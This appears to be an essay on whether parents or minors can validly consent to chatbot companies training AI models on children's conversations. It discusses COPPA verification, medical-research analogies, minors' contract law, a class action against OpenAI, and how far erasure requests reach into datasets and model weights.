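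Parents often agree to things they can't fully predict, though. A mother who sends her son to a school counsellor doesn't know what he will say, but people still treat her permission as valid. She can safely agree because the counsellor has to keep most of what he says confidential. A mother who consents to AI training on her child's chats can also foresee the general risk. If one chat in 200 contained something sensitive and the child had 300 chats a year, the chance of at least one sensitive chat would be about 78% (treating the chats as independent), so she should assume it will happen. Her consent would be comparable to consent for counselling only if the company kept sensitive chats out of the training data.

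A parent could read the chats before the company uses them. Section 312.6 of eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2013), the current text of the COPPA rule, requires a company to let a parent review any personal information it has collected from the child. The section makes no exception for chats about the parent. If a nine-year-old tells a chatbot that her father hits her, he can ask to read the chat, and the company is not liable for showing him if it acts in good faith and follows reasonable procedures. Even in a happy family, a child who knows that a parent reads everything will probably say less.

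The company could show parents only the topics, but a label like "self-harm: 2 chats" would still reveal most of what the child wanted to keep private. It would do better to drop sensitive chats from training without telling anyone, although its filter would miss some. Parental supervision is even harder to justify for teenagers. In a post for EFF, *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) objects to a bill that would prescribe how parents control teenagers' use of AI.

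Consent is also less free if Leo loses Rexy when his mother refuses. COPPA may allow a company to set that condition when it does its own training. The company could reply that nobody needs a dinosaur chatbot and that training helps to pay for a free one. This reply is reasonable if parents can easily find a similar chatbot that doesn't train on children's conversations, but weaker if every competitor has the same terms or the only alternative is a paid version that Leo's family cannot afford.

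Leo's mother can withdraw her permission later, but models already trained may keep some effect of his chats. Her consent can still be valid, since patients validly consent to operations that no surgeon can reverse. Like those patients, she has to know beforehand that the effect may be permanent, so a notice with only the words "you can change your mind at any time" would mislead her. Permanence also matters more when someone else decides, because Leo may disagree with his mother's choice when he is 20 and be unable to undo it.

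Finally, most of the benefit goes to the company and its other customers. Leo's mother may still have the authority to agree, because parents do not have to put the child first in everything. The philosopher Joseph Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, imagines a mother who takes a better job in another city, where her son's new school is adequate but has no music lessons. Millum thinks she may balance her own interests against her son's as long as he is doing well enough. Leo's mother could make the same argument for helping other children if the risk to Leo is small.

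### How medical research handles the same problem

A medical study may also help future patients more than the child who takes part. US federal rules let parents enrol a child in a study that offers the child no benefit if the risk is minimal, roughly that of daily life or a routine check-up. If the risk is slightly higher, the study must be likely to produce vital knowledge about the child's condition, and both parents normally have to agree. An ethics committee must approve the study first, and the researchers normally also ask the child to agree.

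By these standards, Leo's mother could probably agree to training on his questions about volcanoes. It is more doubtful that she could agree to training on a chat in which he describes being bullied. A leak of that chat could hurt him more than most things in his daily life do, and training a general chatbot would not produce vital knowledge about bullied children.

The committee is the more important difference because it limits parents to studies that independent experts have already judged acceptable. This gives some protection to a child whose parent misunderstands the form. Pew Research Center (2026) had such a committee review even a survey that asked teenagers about chatbots. A company that trains on the same teenagers' chats normally needs no outside approval.

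Ethics committees sometimes let researchers study existing medical records without consent, but they still check the risks first. A developer could fairly argue that training is more like these studies than a drug trial, but that does little to justify training without a similar check.

### What verification proves

The table lists the methods that COPPA accepts for checking that consent comes from a parent, and what each one shows.

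| Method | What it shows | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Signed form | Someone returned a signature | A child could have signed it |
| Card or online payment | Someone had the payment details | A child may have borrowed the card |
| Phone or video call with trained staff | The caller seems to be an adult | The adult may not be the parent |
| Identity document checked against a database | The document's details are real | Someone else may have entered them |
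| Knowledge questions | The person knows facts about an adult's past | An older sibling may know them too |
| Photo identification matched to a face | The adult is the person on the document | The adult may not be the parent |
| Email or text message with a further confirmation | Someone controls the address or number | It may belong to the child |

No method on the list checks the child's birth certificate or a custody order, so an aunt or a neighbour could pass most of them. The rule also requires only one parent's consent, so if Leo's parents are separated, his father can consent even if his mother has refused.

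The FTC made card checks easier in 2025 by dropping the requirement that companies use the card in a "monetary transaction". An industry programme that certifies companies' compliance with COPPA called this a step backwards and warned that children under 13 increasingly have debit cards. It also reported that parents choose the card method at most 11% of the time, even when they know they will get a refund. The FTC replied that the programme had given no data on young children's cards, and said it expects more parents to use the method if they aren't charged.

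Knowledge questions ask for what the law firm ZwillGen's *FTC Approves Knowledge-Based Authentication for COPPA Consent* (2014) calls "out-of-wallet" information, meaning facts a thief would not find in a stolen wallet. A child guessing at random on four questions, each with five possible answers, would have a 1 in 625 chance of getting them all right. But the questions only have to be too hard for a child of 12 or under in the household, so a 16-year-old sister might be able to answer them.

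Stricter checks make it harder for genuine parents to consent. The Future of Privacy Forum (2023), a privacy think tank, found that parents get lost in the steps or fail the check because a photo of their identity document is blurry, while children often find a way round it. Carers without a payment card or official identification may be unable to consent.

Even a perfect check that the person consenting is the child's parent would not show that the parent understood what they agreed to. A company that verifies an adult's identity by asking which street they lived on in 2009 could also ask whether it will train on their child's voice recordings. It could then reject the consent if the answer is wrong, though COPPA does not require this.

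### What parents know and do

The best-known evidence on how parents respond to COPPA is a July 2011 online survey of 1,007 American parents of children aged 10 to 14, reported in *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age* (boyd, Hargittai and colleagues, 2011). Facebook banned under-13s, as companies often do to avoid COPPA's duties, but 55% of parents of 12-year-olds said their child had an account. Among parents who knew that their child had joined before 13, 68% had helped to create the account.

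Most of the parents who helped knew that Facebook had a minimum age. Of all the parents surveyed, 78% could think of a reason to let their child join a service while under its minimum age, most often schoolwork, and half would allow it only under supervision. But among parents who thought Facebook had a minimum age, fewer than half knew that it was 13, and about a third thought it was only a recommendation. When the researchers asked why such limits exist, only two parents mentioned privacy.

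boyd and colleagues mainly blame the law. It leads companies to ban children, parents then help children to lie, and the companies collect the data without the consent that COPPA was meant to secure. The answers also suggest that parents were deciding whether their child was mature enough to join, and hardly thinking about data. A parent who enters a false birth date for a 12-year-old on a chatbot today may be doing the same. But the survey is old and concerned a social network, and it relied on parents' own accounts, so the percentages may be quite different for chatbots.

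Many parents do not know whether their child uses a chatbot. *Survey shows parents underestimate their teenagers' use of AI chatbots* reports that 64% of teenagers in Pew's survey said they used one, but only 51% of parents said their teenager did, and over a quarter of parents were unsure. The 13-point gap exceeds the survey's 3.3-point margin of error.

Parents are worried about their children's data. The polling firm SSRS's *How Parents View AI-Enabled Toys for Young Children* reports on a December 2025 survey of 1,004 American parents of children aged up to eight. More than eight in ten were concerned about AI toys collecting their children's personal information. Another Education Week (2026) article reports that most parents in a survey wanted schools' technology suppliers to tell them more about what data generative AI collects and how the companies use it.

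There is less evidence on whether parents know about training. DuckDuckGo's June 2026 survey of US adults, *56% of AI enthusiasts (and a third of all users) tell chatbots* things they keep from other people, found that 53% did not know or were not sure that companies train on chats. Once they knew, 58% were uncomfortable with it. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy, so it has a commercial interest in such results, and its survey did not look at parents separately. None of these surveys asked the more useful question of whether parents who have agreed to training know that they did.

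### Does training close off a child's future?

In 1980 the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future". Some rights, such as choosing a religion, belong only to adults, but other people can violate them while the person is still a child. In Feinberg's example, someone who cut off the legs of a two-month-old baby, who cannot walk yet, would violate the baby's future right to walk down the street. Feinberg called such rights "rights-in-trust", because adults have to protect them until the child can use them. Darby (2013), in *The child's right to an open future*, considers whether the principle applies to circumcision without a medical reason, which parents authorise and a grown man cannot simply undo.

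Publishing a child's secrets can limit the choices the child has as an adult. *Health Sharenting and a Child's Right to Privacy* (Whelan, 2026) describes a mother who posts videos about her eight-year-old's eating disorder to an account with 1.5 million followers. Messages from people with similar struggles make the girl feel less alone, but when she is an adult, she will not be able to choose who learns about the disorder. *Children's Privacy and the Ghost of Social Media Past* (Agarwala, 2025) quotes a young person who had avoided using their legal name for three years because of what people would find by searching for it.

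Training usually does much less harm than publication. If Leo tells Rexy that he still wets the bed and the company trains on the chat, an employer who searches for his name in 2040 will probably find nothing. Leo loses the choice of whether his words go into that model, but that choice hardly seems important to his future. If the model has memorised the message along with his name, a stranger might extract it, and the harm would be closer to that of publication.

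The stored chats are probably a greater threat to a child's future than the training. While the company keeps them, it can lose them in a breach or sell them in a bankruptcy with the child's name attached. Policy Horizons Canada, a government foresight body, warns in *Data collected about children could reshape their lives* (2025) that children need to be able to make mistakes without severe and lasting consequences. That is a good reason to delete chats early, even if the company has permission to train on them.

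What Feinberg's argument proves depends on how many options parents must keep open. Millum describes a strong reading, under which they must preserve, as far as feasible, every option that an adult would have a right to choose. Under this reading, Leo's mother could not agree to training, because he would lose the option of keeping his words out of every model. But the reading has implausible results. Millum imagines a father who refuses to have his baby baptised into a sect that admits only people baptised as infants. The father permanently closes off an option, yet he hardly seems to violate his daughter's rights.

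A more moderate reading of the right to an open future requires parents to preserve only a reasonable range of important options. Millum objects that Feinberg's argument gives no method for deciding which options are important, so the right itself adds nothing. The objection seems correct for training. The main questions are how likely anyone is to connect the words with Leo and how much that would hurt him, and we can ask both without mentioning an open future.

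Millum also points out that cutting off a baby's legs wrongs the baby now, whatever happens later. Likewise, if a stranger reads a 13-year-old's message about self-harm, that wrongs her at 13. Feinberg's idea is more helpful for disclosures that do not trouble the child yet. An eight-year-old may cheerfully describe his father's drinking, but at 25 mind very much that a company kept the story.

### Repairing parental consent

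Section 4(b)(3) of the pending U.S. Senate bill sets detailed conditions for a parent's consent, though only to letting a chatbot draw on a conversation for longer, not to training. A legislature that wanted to allow training with a parent's consent could adapt them as follows:

- The parent agrees to training through a separate action, not by accepting general terms.
- The setting is off until the parent turns it on.
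- The company first explains clearly what it will do, the risks, the limits the parent has chosen and how to withdraw.
- The screen must not obscure or impair the parent's choice.
- The child can use the chatbot either way.
- Withdrawing takes no more steps than agreeing, through a control that is at least as prominent.
- The parent can choose from a range of options, not just all or nothing.

These conditions would make consent much freer and more specific. A range of options would also help because parents cannot know what a child will say. Leo's mother could allow training on his questions about dinosaurs but not on anything about his health or family, although this would depend on how well the company's software could tell them apart. Withdrawing consent would still not change a finished model, and the company would have to say so in its explanation.

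With these safeguards, a parent could reasonably agree to training on ordinary chats for a stated purpose. Consent to train on everything a child ever says would still be too vague, however well the company designed the screen.

An expiry date would limit the damage from consent that a parent has forgotten giving. If consent to training lapsed after a year and Leo's mother never thought about it again, the company could use one year of his chats instead of the five years until he turned 13. Companies told the FTC that extra consent requests cause "consent fatigue", in which parents stop paying attention. This fatigue would matter less if consent lapsed by default, because ignoring a request would count as refusing it.

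Asking again at 18 seems fair, since the person could then decide about their own words. If they did not answer, the company should delete any remaining chats and leave them out of future training. This could work for someone who wrote the chats at 16. For Leo, the company would have to keep his chats for ten years, linked to his identity, to ask him about them, so it would be better to delete them when he is nine.

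If training were off unless a parent agreed to it, companies would have less data, and the children it came from would not be a representative group. If the parents of 5% of a million children agreed, a company would have chats from 50,000 children. That may be plenty for adapting a speech recogniser, but children whose carers lack a payment card or official identification would probably be under-represented, and the recogniser might recognise their speech less accurately.

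## Can a minor agree?

A parent who permits training is deciding about words that someone else will write. A company could instead ask the teenager who writes them, and in a loose sense every chatbot company already does, because new users have to click something to open an account. What that click is worth depends on which of four ideas people mean by "agree":

- **Capacity** is the ability to understand a decision, weigh it and choose. It varies with the decision, so a nine-year-old may have the capacity to choose a haircut but not an operation.
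- **Legal competence** is the power to make a decision that the law treats as valid. A 17-year-old who understands mortgages perfectly well usually still can't take one out.
- **Assent** is a child's own agreement, which supplements a parent's permission but does not replace it.
- **Acceptance** is the act that forms a contract, such as clicking a button. Users can accept terms they haven't read, provided the company made the terms easy enough to notice.

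A child's understanding, legal capacity to consent and actual agreement do not always occur together. In Britain, a child can consent alone to an online service's use of her data from age 13, so a 12-year-old cannot, however well she understands AI training. US rules on medical research define assent as a child's active agreement, which means that failing to object is not enough. By that standard, a teenager who never opens the settings page where training is on by default has not assented.

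### Evolving capacities and the Gillick test

Article 5 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the United States has never ratified, says that parents should guide their children in line with the children's "evolving capacities". As children become more capable, parents should advise more and decide less. The committee that monitors the Convention applied this to digital services in its General Comment 25 (2021). If a company relies on consent to use a child's data, the consent should come from the child or a parent, depending on the child's age and evolving capacity. The committee named no age, so the comment is little help to a company deciding which 14-year-olds it can ask.

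English law has a more practical test, which comes from Victoria Gillick's challenge to government guidance that let doctors give girls under 16 contraceptive advice without telling their parents. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against her in 1985 by three votes to two. Lord Scarman held that a parent's right to decide gives way once the child has enough understanding and intelligence to "understand fully what is proposed". A child who passes this test is legally competent to make that decision.

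Imagine applying the test to Amira, a 15-year-old in Leeds, when a company asks whether it may train on her chats. She would have to understand that:

- the company will use the chats to change a model that strangers use, which is different from the chatbot remembering her
- reviewers may read some of them
- her permission covers chats she hasn't written yet, including whatever she says about her friends and family
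- the model could occasionally repeat something she wrote
- if she changes her mind, models already trained will stay as they are
- most of the benefit will go to the company and its other users.

Amira would not need to know how a model's weights change, just as a patient doesn't need to know how the contraceptive pill acts on the pituitary gland. Most 15-year-olds could probably understand each point if someone explained it well. Permission for future chats is the hardest to weigh, because Amira has to guess what she might confide months from now when she is upset.

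The comparison with medicine also has limits. A doctor meets the patient and gains nothing if she says yes. Under the conditions Lord Fraser set out in the same case, the doctor must also believe that the advice is in her best interests. A chatbot company will never meet its millions of users, and it profits when they agree. It could test Amira's understanding with a few questions, as it could a parent's, but nobody would consider whether training on her conversations was good for her.

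### What children know about companies and data

In 2017 Emily McReynolds and colleagues at the University of Washington published interviews with a small group of parents and their children, aged about six to ten, who had played with two connected toys, including a talking dinosaur called CogniToys Dino. The children often didn't realise that other people might be able to hear what they told the toys.

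Teenagers know more, but they think about privacy mostly in terms of other people. Mariya Stoilova, Sonia Livingstone and Rishita Nandagiri held focus groups with 169 British children aged 11 to 16 and published the results in 2020. The children tended to see personal data as something they controlled, because they decided what to share and with whom, so they misunderstood what schools and companies collect and infer without the children telling them. A teenager who thinks this way might worry about her mother reading a chat but never consider what the company does with it. The focus groups predate ChatGPT, and they show how these children reasoned but don't measure what percentage of teenagers understand data collection.

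There is much less evidence about AI training in particular. Many adults in DuckDuckGo's survey were unsure whether companies train on chats, and teenagers are unlikely to know much more.

Children who don't know how training works may still be able to understand it, though. In a 2019 experiment, Tom Hitron and colleagues had about 30 children, roughly 10 to 13 years old, teach a computer to recognise gestures. The children who both supplied examples and checked the computer's mistakes learned the basic ideas of machine learning and could apply them to everyday technology. If a short exercise can teach this to a 12-year-old, a company can hardly argue that training is too complicated to explain to Amira. Judging whether to hand over private conversations is harder, however, than knowing that examples shape a model.

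### Calm decisions and emotional conversations

Teenagers reason well when they have time and nothing upsets them. In 1982 the psychologists Lois Weithorn and Susan Campbell asked 96 people aged 9, 14, 18 and 21 to make hypothetical decisions about medical treatment. The 14-year-olds did about as well as the adults. The 9-year-olds understood less and reasoned less well, but their choices were similarly sensible.

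A much larger 2019 study by Grace Icenogle and colleagues tested 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. The ability to reason and remember reached adult levels at around 16, but the ability to restrain oneself in emotional, exciting or risky situations reached them only after 18.

Neither study involved chatbots, but together they suggest that deciding whether to allow training on one's conversations takes different abilities from controlling what one says in them. At 15 or 16, Amira could probably make a reasonable decision about training if she were calm and the settings page were clear. She may be much worse at holding back at midnight after a break-up, and her earlier decision would still cover whatever she typed then.

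A company could reduce this problem by keeping a teenager's new chats out of training for 30 days and letting her remove any she regrets during that time. It should also never ask for permission to train on her chats in the middle of a conversation. Feedback buttons come close to this, because a teenager who presses thumbs-down is usually annoyed by a reply and isn't thinking about donating the conversation.

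### What a minor's contract is worth

Contract law requires far less understanding than the Gillick test. A minor in California can make most contracts "in the same manner as an adult", but can also cancel them, according to Counsel Stack's *California Family Code § 6700*. Justia's *California Family Code Section 6710-6713* (2010) allows cancellation before the age of 18 "or within a reasonable time afterwards". Some contracts cannot be cancelled, including some for necessities. Faegre Drinker's *Does California's Right for Minors to Disaffirm “Contracts” Apply to Online Purchases?* (2024) notes that minors have a similar right to cancel throughout the United States.

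A contract that a minor can cancel is **voidable**, which means that it binds the company unless and until the minor cancels. A **void** contract never had any legal effect, so nobody has to cancel it. According to FindLaw's *California Family Code § 6701*, a minor cannot:

- "give a delegation of power"
- make a contract about land or buildings
- make a contract about personal property that is not in the minor's "immediate possession or control".

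The difference matters because chatbot terms contain much more than permission to use data. A mother told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that Character.AI had forced her family into arbitration, a private alternative to court, based on a contract her son had supposedly signed at 15. She said the contract capped the company's liability at $100.

### *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*

On 13 October 2026 a mother from Hawaii sued OpenAI in the federal court for the Northern District of California on behalf of her 12-year-old daughter and 16-year-old son. According to *Hawaii Mother Sues OpenAI Over Children's Data* (Maxwell, 2026), the daughter had started using ChatGPT in February with questions about dinner and homework. Later she sent it selfies because she was worried about acne, and asked what a normal weight was for her age. Her brother used it for schoolwork and advice about relationships.

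Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Federal Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) gives a detailed account of the claim. The family wants to represent everyone in the United States who clicked "Continue" on ChatGPT's terms while under 18 and then gave it at least one token of data, from November 2022 onwards. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI requires a parent's permission for users under 18 but accepts a child's click as proof of it, which California law does not allow.
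2. The terms are void because they involve a delegation of power and property outside the child's possession.
3. OpenAI therefore had no valid permission to take the children's data and train on it, and the arbitration clause is void too.
4. OpenAI must give up what it gained, including a share of the company.

*OpenAI sued over children safety and data use* (Arntz, 2026) reports an allegation that a child under 13 kept using ChatGPT after telling it her age. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "misguided" and points to its protections for younger users, but it has not published a detailed defence. No ruling on the claims has been reported.

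#### Are the terms void?

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 891* (2021) added section 1568.5 to the Civil Code, under which a minor's statement that a parent has consented does not count as consent. The text in Counsel Stack's *California Civil Code § 1568.5* limits this rule to "purposes of this chapter", which covers consent to contracts, not privacy. Because a minor can make most contracts without a parent, OpenAI could argue that it has a contract with the child and doesn't need one with the mother.

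That argument might be awkward for OpenAI, because it has relied on its permission rule before. When the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued the company, it said in its defence that users under 18 need parental consent, according to eMarketer's *OpenAI defends ChatGPT amid lawsuits over mental health harms*. A judge may have little sympathy for a company that cites this rule against families but does not check whether parents have agreed.

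The claim that the terms are void faces a more serious obstacle in *C.M.D. v. Facebook, Inc* (2015). In that case, the Ninth Circuit rejected the same two arguments, which minors had made against terms that let Facebook use their names and pictures in advertisements. The judges held that a delegation of power means appointing an agent to act on the minor's behalf and for the minor's benefit, whereas Facebook was acting for itself. OpenAI also trains models for itself. According to *Court Rules That Kids Can Be Bound By Facebook’s Member Agreement*, the trial court had reasoned more simply that accepting a website's terms is no more a delegation of power than any ordinary contract.

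The argument about property is somewhat stronger. A girl who clicks "Continue" in February agrees to the use of photos and messages she will create in March, so she doesn't possess them yet. The appeal judges thought the provision was meant to stop minors from signing away future rights, and training has more lasting effects than an advertisement. But Facebook's terms also covered future pictures, and the judges still upheld them. It is also unclear whether a chat is property at all.

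Another case against Facebook, *I.B. v. Facebook*, offers the family some support. *Minors' Suit Over Facebook Credits Survives in Part* (Balasubramani, 2012) describes two boys who spent hundreds of dollars or more of their parents' money on credits for games. The judge accepted that the money was not in the boys' possession, so the purchases could be void. That reasoning applies much better to a payment card than to a selfie a girl has taken with her own phone. It might apply to a father's payslip that his child uploads for help with percentages.

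Under current case law, OpenAI would probably win on this point, but the 2015 decision is not a binding precedent, so another judge could disagree with it.

#### Cancelling instead

If the terms are only voidable, each child can still cancel them. In *I.B.*, the judge thought that minors could cancel a contract even after enjoying its benefits. But they have to cancel all of it. In *C.M.D.*, the minors kept using Facebook after they sued, and the judges took this as a sign that they did not want to cancel. The two children from Hawaii would therefore be wise to stop using ChatGPT.

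Cancellation would work poorly in a class action because millions of teenagers would have to choose it, and many want to keep their accounts. That is probably one reason the family argues that the terms were void for everybody from the start.

OpenAI may also ask the judge to send the dispute to arbitration before considering any of this. Maatman, Anderson and Bjork (2025), in *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration*, describe a girl who played the mobile game Coin Master. Her lawyers wrote to its owner cancelling "all contracts". The judge, who sits in the same district as the OpenAI case, held that an arbitrator had to decide whether the cancellation was valid, because the letter attacked the terms as a whole without singling out the clause that gave the arbitrator that power. The family suing OpenAI could answer that a void contract gives an arbitrator no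 power, but they would be safer also attacking that clause directly.

#### Would a void contract make the training unlawful?

If the terms are void, OpenAI loses a permission, which matters only if it needed one. Whether it did depends on the child's age.

OpenAI probably needed the mother's consent under COPPA for the 12-year-old if it knew her age. If she is the child who told ChatGPT her age, that would help show OpenAI knew, although it could say that only its software saw the message. Private individuals cannot sue under COPPA itself. Her 16-year-old brother is too old to be covered by COPPA, and no general federal law requires permission to train on a teenager's chats.

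The family therefore relies on unjust enrichment, the principle that people must return gains it would be unfair to keep. In a 2020 case about Facebook's tracking of logged-out users, the Ninth Circuit held that California law can require a company to hand over profits unjustly earned from people's data, even if those people lost no money. OpenAI would probably reply that these children chose to send their messages and got useful answers in return. That would justify reading the messages to answer them, but not also training on them.

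OpenAI might also rely on its privacy policy. In another case, it argued that an adult user had agreed to alleged disclosures by accepting the policy, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit* (2026). That argument is less persuasive against a minor who is entitled to cancel. The family's best argument is probably that nobody with the power to agree to training ever did, which could succeed even if a court found the terms merely voidable.

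In Europe, the same finding might change very little. A company whose legal basis for training is legitimate interests does not rely on its contract with the child, so it could keep training without the contract.

#### What is a token worth?

The family asks for an equity stake in OpenAI or the stake's value in cash, with each child's share proportional to the tokens that child contributed. They compare OpenAI to someone who steals grapes, makes wine from them, and then has to pay for the wine rather than the grapes.

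One way to calculate a girl's share is to assume that OpenAI trained its models on 20 trillion tokens and is worth $1 trillion, slightly less than the family says. If all of that value came from the data, each token would be worth five cents, and a girl who had written 100,000 tokens would receive $5,000. But much of OpenAI's value comes from its chips, engineers and customers. If the data accounted for a tenth of that value, she would receive $500.

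Tokens are also a poor measure of what a company has taken from a child. A boy who pastes in a long encyclopaedia article contributes thousands of tokens that he didn't write, while a girl who types that she has stopped eating contributes fewer than ten. If payment were by the token, she would receive almost nothing for the message she would most want the company not to have. The proposed class also includes teenagers who turned training off, whose chats may never have been used for training.

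Fortune (2015) reported a similar difficulty later in the dispute over Facebook credits. The judge let a class of perhaps hundreds of thousands of minors seek changes to Facebook's practices, but not refunds as a group, because the amounts would vary from case to case. A formula based on tokens might partly overcome this objection, since a computer can count tokens. The court would still have to find out whose chats OpenAI had used, and perhaps subtract the value of the free service.

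Bot Mutiny does not list deleting the children's chats or retraining any model among the family's demands. Winning every listed demand would give the children money or shares, but OpenAI could still have the selfies.

A victory for children could also affect adults. Commenting on *I.B.*, the law professor Eric Goldman warned that if children can escape any website's terms, websites must either accept constant lawsuits or check everyone's age.

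### Privacy from parents

A 16-year-old who thinks she is pregnant may ask a chatbot because she cannot ask her mother. If she needed her mother's permission to use the chatbot, she might not ask anyone.

Health law recognises this problem. A parent usually has to consent to a minor's medical care (National Center for Youth Law, 2024), but California makes exceptions for some kinds of care. *Family Code section 6920* (Public.Law) states that a parent's consent "is not necessary" for the kinds it lists. According to *California Minor Consent and Confidentiality Laws* (National Center for Youth Law, 2014), a minor of any age can consent to pregnancy care other than sterilisation, and the provider may not tell her parents unless she agrees. Parents keep control of some riskier treatments, such as psychiatric drugs. The GDPR's preamble similarly says that a child should not need a parent's consent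 to use counselling services offered directly to children, though a general chatbot may not qualify as one.

These rules are a good argument against letting parents read a teenager's chats or making her get permission before she can ask for help, but a much weaker one against letting parents refuse to have her chats used for training. If her mother can turn training off without seeing any chats, the girl still gets her answer and her mother learns nothing about it. The girl might even welcome the refusal, because a clinic has to keep her secret from almost everyone, while a chatbot company that trains on her messages uses them for its own purposes.

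Silbaugh and Caplan-Bricker (2025), in *Regulating Social Media Through Family Law*, argue that states could base social media regulation on parents' legal authority. Parents can be a useful counterweight to a large company, which has little reason to listen to one teenager. But they should not be able to overrule her refusal. If either she or a parent objects to training, the company should not train on her conversations.

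One possible exception is a 17-year-old who wants speech software to learn from her stammer. She can probably reason about that choice as well as her mother can. She should be able to agree alone if the request is specific and she can listen to the recordings before she sends them. Permission that covers all her future chats is harder to defend.

### Asking again at 18

In contract law, a user who accepted a company's terms at 14 may lose the right to cancel them if she keeps chatting long after she turns 18 without cancelling them, because the "reasonable time" for doing so has passed. For training, by contrast, any permission that she or her parents gave should lapse on the day she turns 18, and the company should leave training off until she turns it on.

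The company should ask a user who has turned 18 about her old and new chats separately. She may be happy to share her university essays but not what she wrote at 15 about her parents' divorce. She should have a few months to search the old chats before deciding, since the research on self-restraint suggests that people do not mature suddenly at 18. If the company has already trained a model on any of the old chats, it should tell her when it asks.

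False birth dates would make this harder. If a girl of 13 claimed to be 18 when she signed up, the company would never ask her, because it would think she had been an adult from the start. She should be able to correct the date later and have the company treat her earlier chats as a minor's. The company should not close her account for admitting the lie, or hardly anyone would admit it.

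## What a removal request can reach

Companies rarely ask users for consent again when they turn 18, so a person who regrets an old conversation usually has to request removal herself. Suppose Hannah, who is 19, used a chatbot called Moth for a few months in 2020, when she was 13. She told it about her parents' fights and a teacher who frightened her. Moth's owner trained its models on the chats, and she now wants all of it removed.

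Hannah is probably thinking only of the chat log, but "all of it" could also mean the backups, reviewers' notes, the training dataset, the reward model and the chatbot's weights. It could even include copies of the weights that other people have downloaded, and distilled models, which a developer trains to imitate a larger model's output.

### Who can make the request

COPPA gives parents the right to deletion. If Hannah had been 12, her mother could have told the company to delete the chats and stop using them, but Hannah was 13, too old for the rule to apply.

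It is unclear whether a mother keeps this right after her child grows up. A company could argue that Hannah is no longer a child under the rule, and her mother could reply that the chats are still information collected from a child. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023), which settled its case against Amazon over the Alexa voice assistant, gives the mother some support because it continues to protect the data in a child's unused profile even if the child has since turned 13. The right does not pass to Hannah on either reading.

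Article 17 of the GDPR gives the right to erasure to the person the data concerns, so Hannah could use it herself if she lived in Dublin. She would need one of the grounds the article lists. She could argue that the company no longer needs chats from 2020, that she withdraws her consent, or that the company never had a lawful ground for training. Another ground covers data a company collected while offering an online service directly to a child. The GDPR's preamble explains that a child may consent without fully understanding the risks, and that the person can still use the right as an adult.

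The erasure ground for children's data refers to Article 8, which concerns consent, so a company that relied on legitimate interests might argue that the ground doesn't apply. In that case, Hannah should also object to the use of her chats under Article 21. The company would then have to delete them unless it had an overriding reason to keep using them, and it is hard to think of one for a 13-year-old's account of her parents' fights.

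California's statute, reproduced in Greenberg Traurig's *California Consumer Privacy Act*, lets a consumer ask a business to delete personal information "which the business has collected from the consumer". The law applies mainly to larger companies and sets no age limit. Its wording covers what Hannah typed, but probably not what a friend told Moth about her, whereas Article 17 covers both.

Hannah also has to show that the account was hers. California's regulations, reproduced in Prighter's *Requests to Delete*, let a business refuse a request if it cannot verify who is asking. If she has lost the email address she used at 13, she might instead describe chats that only their author would remember. Companies should accept weaker proof for deletion than for access, because an impostor who deletes her old chats does her less harm than one who reads them.

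### From the chat log to the training dataset

The table shows how far a request probably reaches. The COPPA column assumes that Hannah was 12 at the time and that her mother asked before she turned 13.

| Object | COPPA | GDPR, Article 17 | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat log | Delete | Delete | Delete or de-identify |
| Backups | Delete; the rule has no separate provision | Delete, perhaps after a delay | May wait until the company restores or uses the backup |
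| Reviewers' notes | Delete if they identify her | Delete if they relate to her | Delete her own words; the rest is doubtful |
| Training dataset | Delete chats that identify her | Delete chats that identify her | Delete or de-identify |
| Reward model | Unsettled | Depends on what someone could extract | Probably nothing if it outputs only scores |
| Chatbot's weights | Unsettled | Depends on what someone could extract | Stop the system from outputting her information |
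| Distilled models | Unsettled | Each model needs its own assessment | As for the chatbot's weights |
| Downloaded copies | The rule has no provision on them | Tell recipients, where feasible | Free downloads may fall outside the duty to notify |

The chat log is the easiest record to remove, but even here California lets a company de-identify or aggregate the information instead of erasing it. The company could therefore keep Hannah's sentences without her name if nothing else in them identified her.

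Deleting one user's chats from an old backup may mean restoring and rewriting the whole file. California's rule, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *7022(d)*, lets a company delay the deletion until it restores the backup to an active system or next uses it commercially. If Moth's owner restored a 2021 backup in 2027 to build a new dataset, it would then have to remove Hannah's chats. It would need a list of past deletions to know this, and the list would have to identify her somehow. The GDPR contains no exception for backups, but Britain's regulator accepts that a company may put the data "beyond use" until it overwrites the backup.

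The two legal systems differ more in how they treat reviewers' notes. A note might read "13 or so, upset, reply too cold, 2 out of 5". The Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2017 that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, and a reviewer's comments on Hannah's state of mind are much the same. In California, the company could argue that it collected the note from its reviewer, not from Hannah.

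The training dataset is harder to search because companies often separate chats from accounts before training. Under the GDPR, a company that can no longer identify someone does not have to answer their erasure request unless they provide information that lets the company identify them. Hannah is unlikely to remember her exact words from six years ago, but the company may still have them in the log. The company should search its datasets for passages from the log before deleting it, because the log is its best means of finding the other copies.

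### Do the weights contain personal data?

Article 17 covers only personal data, so if a model's weights contain none, Hannah's request applies only to the dataset. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), by the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, argues that a model's weights never contain personal data.

The paper uses the invented name Mia Müller as an example. A typical model splits it into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and no part of the model stores the whole name. The weights only make "ller" likely to follow "Mü" in certain contexts. Unlike an IP address or an exam script, "ller" does not point to a particular person. The paper concludes that people can demand erasure of what they type into a chatbot and what it outputs, but not of anything in the model.

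Researchers have nevertheless made models repeat personal details from their training data. The Hamburg regulator replies that such attacks take specialist skills, usually require the original data to check the results, and might be illegal in Germany. These points matter because, under EU case law, information is personal only if someone can identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. One research team spent only $200 on queries, but the regulator objects that this figure leaves out the researchers' time and the nine terabytes of text they used for comparison.

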